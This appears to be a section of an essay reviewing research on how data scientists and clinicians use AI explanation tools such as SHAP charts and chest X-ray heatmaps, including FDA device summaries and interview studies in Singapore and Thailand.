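Data scientists don't always use explanation tools well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Each participant had charts either from SHAP or from a model that is interpretable by design. The researchers had planted six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the charts. Only four people questioned the spike. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided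 that it made sense.

In a follow-up survey of 197 people, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of them false charts, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did, and few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. Both studies lacked a group without charts, so they can't show whether the tools caused people to overlook problems or merely failed to prevent it.

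Both papers describe a period before language models changed how data scientists work. The concern has outlasted the tools, and Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such aids. More recent evidence is available on what hospitals now show their doctors.

### What authorised medical devices display

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 public summaries of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2021 to 2025, and analysed 519 of them. Only 18, or 3.5 percent, disclosed any method of explanation, usually a saliency map, a highlighted region or some other generic picture. The yearly share never exceeded 5.5 percent. If the summaries they excluded for lack of relevant evidence also disclosed none, the share of all 1,105 was 1.6 percent.

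A hospital usually can't learn from the public summary whether a device explains its output, let alone whether anyone has tested the explanation. The share of devices that show no explanation may be lower than 96 percent, because Salih and colleagues audited documents, and a manufacturer can leave a heatmap out of its summary and still put it on the screen.

Some devices show no heatmap for a legal reason. In the United States, software that only moves urgent scans to the front of the queue belongs to a separate category. According to the federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, such a device "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location". Lunit sells chest X-ray software in this category. According to the FDA summary, posted online by Innolitics, the software gives a result for the film as a whole and is not meant to direct attention to parts of the image. In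 Singapore, however, doctors who use Lunit's chest X-ray software see a heatmap and a table of suspected abnormalities. A product's legal category can therefore affect whether a doctor sees a heatmap as much as the network's capabilities do.

Even when a device provides a heatmap, there is no agreed way to check it. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA propose a scorecard with four criteria: whether similar images get similar explanations, whether the explanation matches an expert's, whether it matches the model, and whether it helps users. They tried out the first three on 150 artificial mammograms, using two methods related to Grad-CAM. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the X-ray dose fell or the image was rotated, although the model's accuracy held steady.

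That is a good reason to test maps under realistic conditions, but an unstable map isn't always a bad one. If the network reached the same answer from different evidence, a faithful map should change. A stable map can also be useless, like the output of an edge detector.

Written explanations could in principle replace maps, and language models can now produce them easily, but the methods disclosed in the US summaries were mostly visual. Some research prototypes combine text and visuals. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a system that pairs charts of a patient's changing risk with recommendations from a language model. Sixteen clinicians tried it, and the results indicated a lower mental workload. Junior clinicians used it to structure their analysis, while experts used it more as something to argue with.

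In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026), 11 radiologists and 10 AI specialists in Thailand discussed software for chest X-rays. Some radiologists wanted to know why the software had flagged an area as well as where it was. The AI specialists suggested adding short texts in the style of a radiology report, but radiologists warned against cluttering the screen. These texts would also need to be tested for faithfulness, as GPT-4V's explanations did in the skin study.

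### Heatmaps in routine care

Studies of routine care can reveal the effects of real stakes, time pressure and habit, which are hard to reproduce in an experiment. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026), 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore described working with Lunit's software, which showed them a heatmap in their usual image viewer. They could act on the result at once or wait for a radiologist, who eventually read every film.

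The doctors found the heatmap helpful when it marked a single abnormality. It was less helpful when it highlighted several areas, which left one doctor "scratching my head" and unable to decide. The software also couldn't compare a film with earlier ones, so healing pneumonia still appeared abnormal.

Many doctors thought the software raised too many alarms, and judging by the clinic's figures, they seem to have been right. The clinic had set a low threshold to avoid missing disease. In an earlier test at that threshold, the software caught 93.2 percent of abnormal films and cleared 71.7 percent of normal ones. Over ten weeks in 2025, it flagged 410 of 587 films, or 69.8 percent. If it performed as it had in the test, about 64 percent of the films must have been abnormal. That seems high for primary care, so false alarms were probably more common than in the test.

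Several doctors were cautious because they worried about their legal responsibility if they acted on the software's answer and it was wrong. They accepted the software largely because a radiologist would check the film afterwards. Time pressure mattered less than one might expect. One doctor saw more than 40 patients a day but ordered perhaps two chest X-rays, so reading them faster saved little time. In a reader experiment, by contrast, participants only read images and face no legal liability for wrong answers.

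Habit is even harder to study in an experiment. The Thai radiologists had used such software daily for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. At 250 working days a year, that is roughly 31,000 films each, whereas the radiologists in Senoner's experiment read 50. Several said they studied the film and formed a diagnosis before looking at the software's output, then returned to the film. They had learned its typical mistakes, such as flagging nipple shadows or the wires of a heart monitor, and knew which findings to check again. The Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and Penders similarly learned what a system could do by experimenting with it.

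This kind of knowledge may protect users better than any single heatmap, and an afternoon's experiment would miss it. But the knowledge applies only to one version of one product. An update could replace the familiar mistakes with new ones, and radiologists might keep checking the wrong places for some time.

People can also learn from experience to discount the software. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed radiologists who had used an FDA-cleared tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. A third of them (22 of 65) said the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, and only about one in ten reported reading scans faster. They were much more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with them. If people trust a tool only when it agrees with them, it can make them more confident but will rarely correct their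 mistakes.

All of these studies rely on interviews or surveys, so they record what clinicians say they do. A radiologist who reports always studying the film first may not do so at the end of a long shift. *Radiology AI Lab* (Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory that could check such reports by tracking radiologists' eye movements, heart rate and facial expressions as they use AI. Eye tracking could show whether they look at the heatmap before the film or ignore the heatmap altogether, although they may behave differently in a laboratory, where no patient is waiting.

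The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. Some of the Singapore doctors thought that radiologists' reports were arriving faster and gave the software some of the credit, but the interviews can't separate its effect from a change in staffing or workload. If these doctors are also making better decisions, the cause could be the prediction, the table of abnormalities, the faster radiologist's report or the heatmap. A clinic could test the heatmap's effect by hiding only the heatmap in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the doctors' decisions with the radiologists' final reports. This would need only a small change to the software, a button to switch the heatmap on and off, which several Thai radiologists already wanted.
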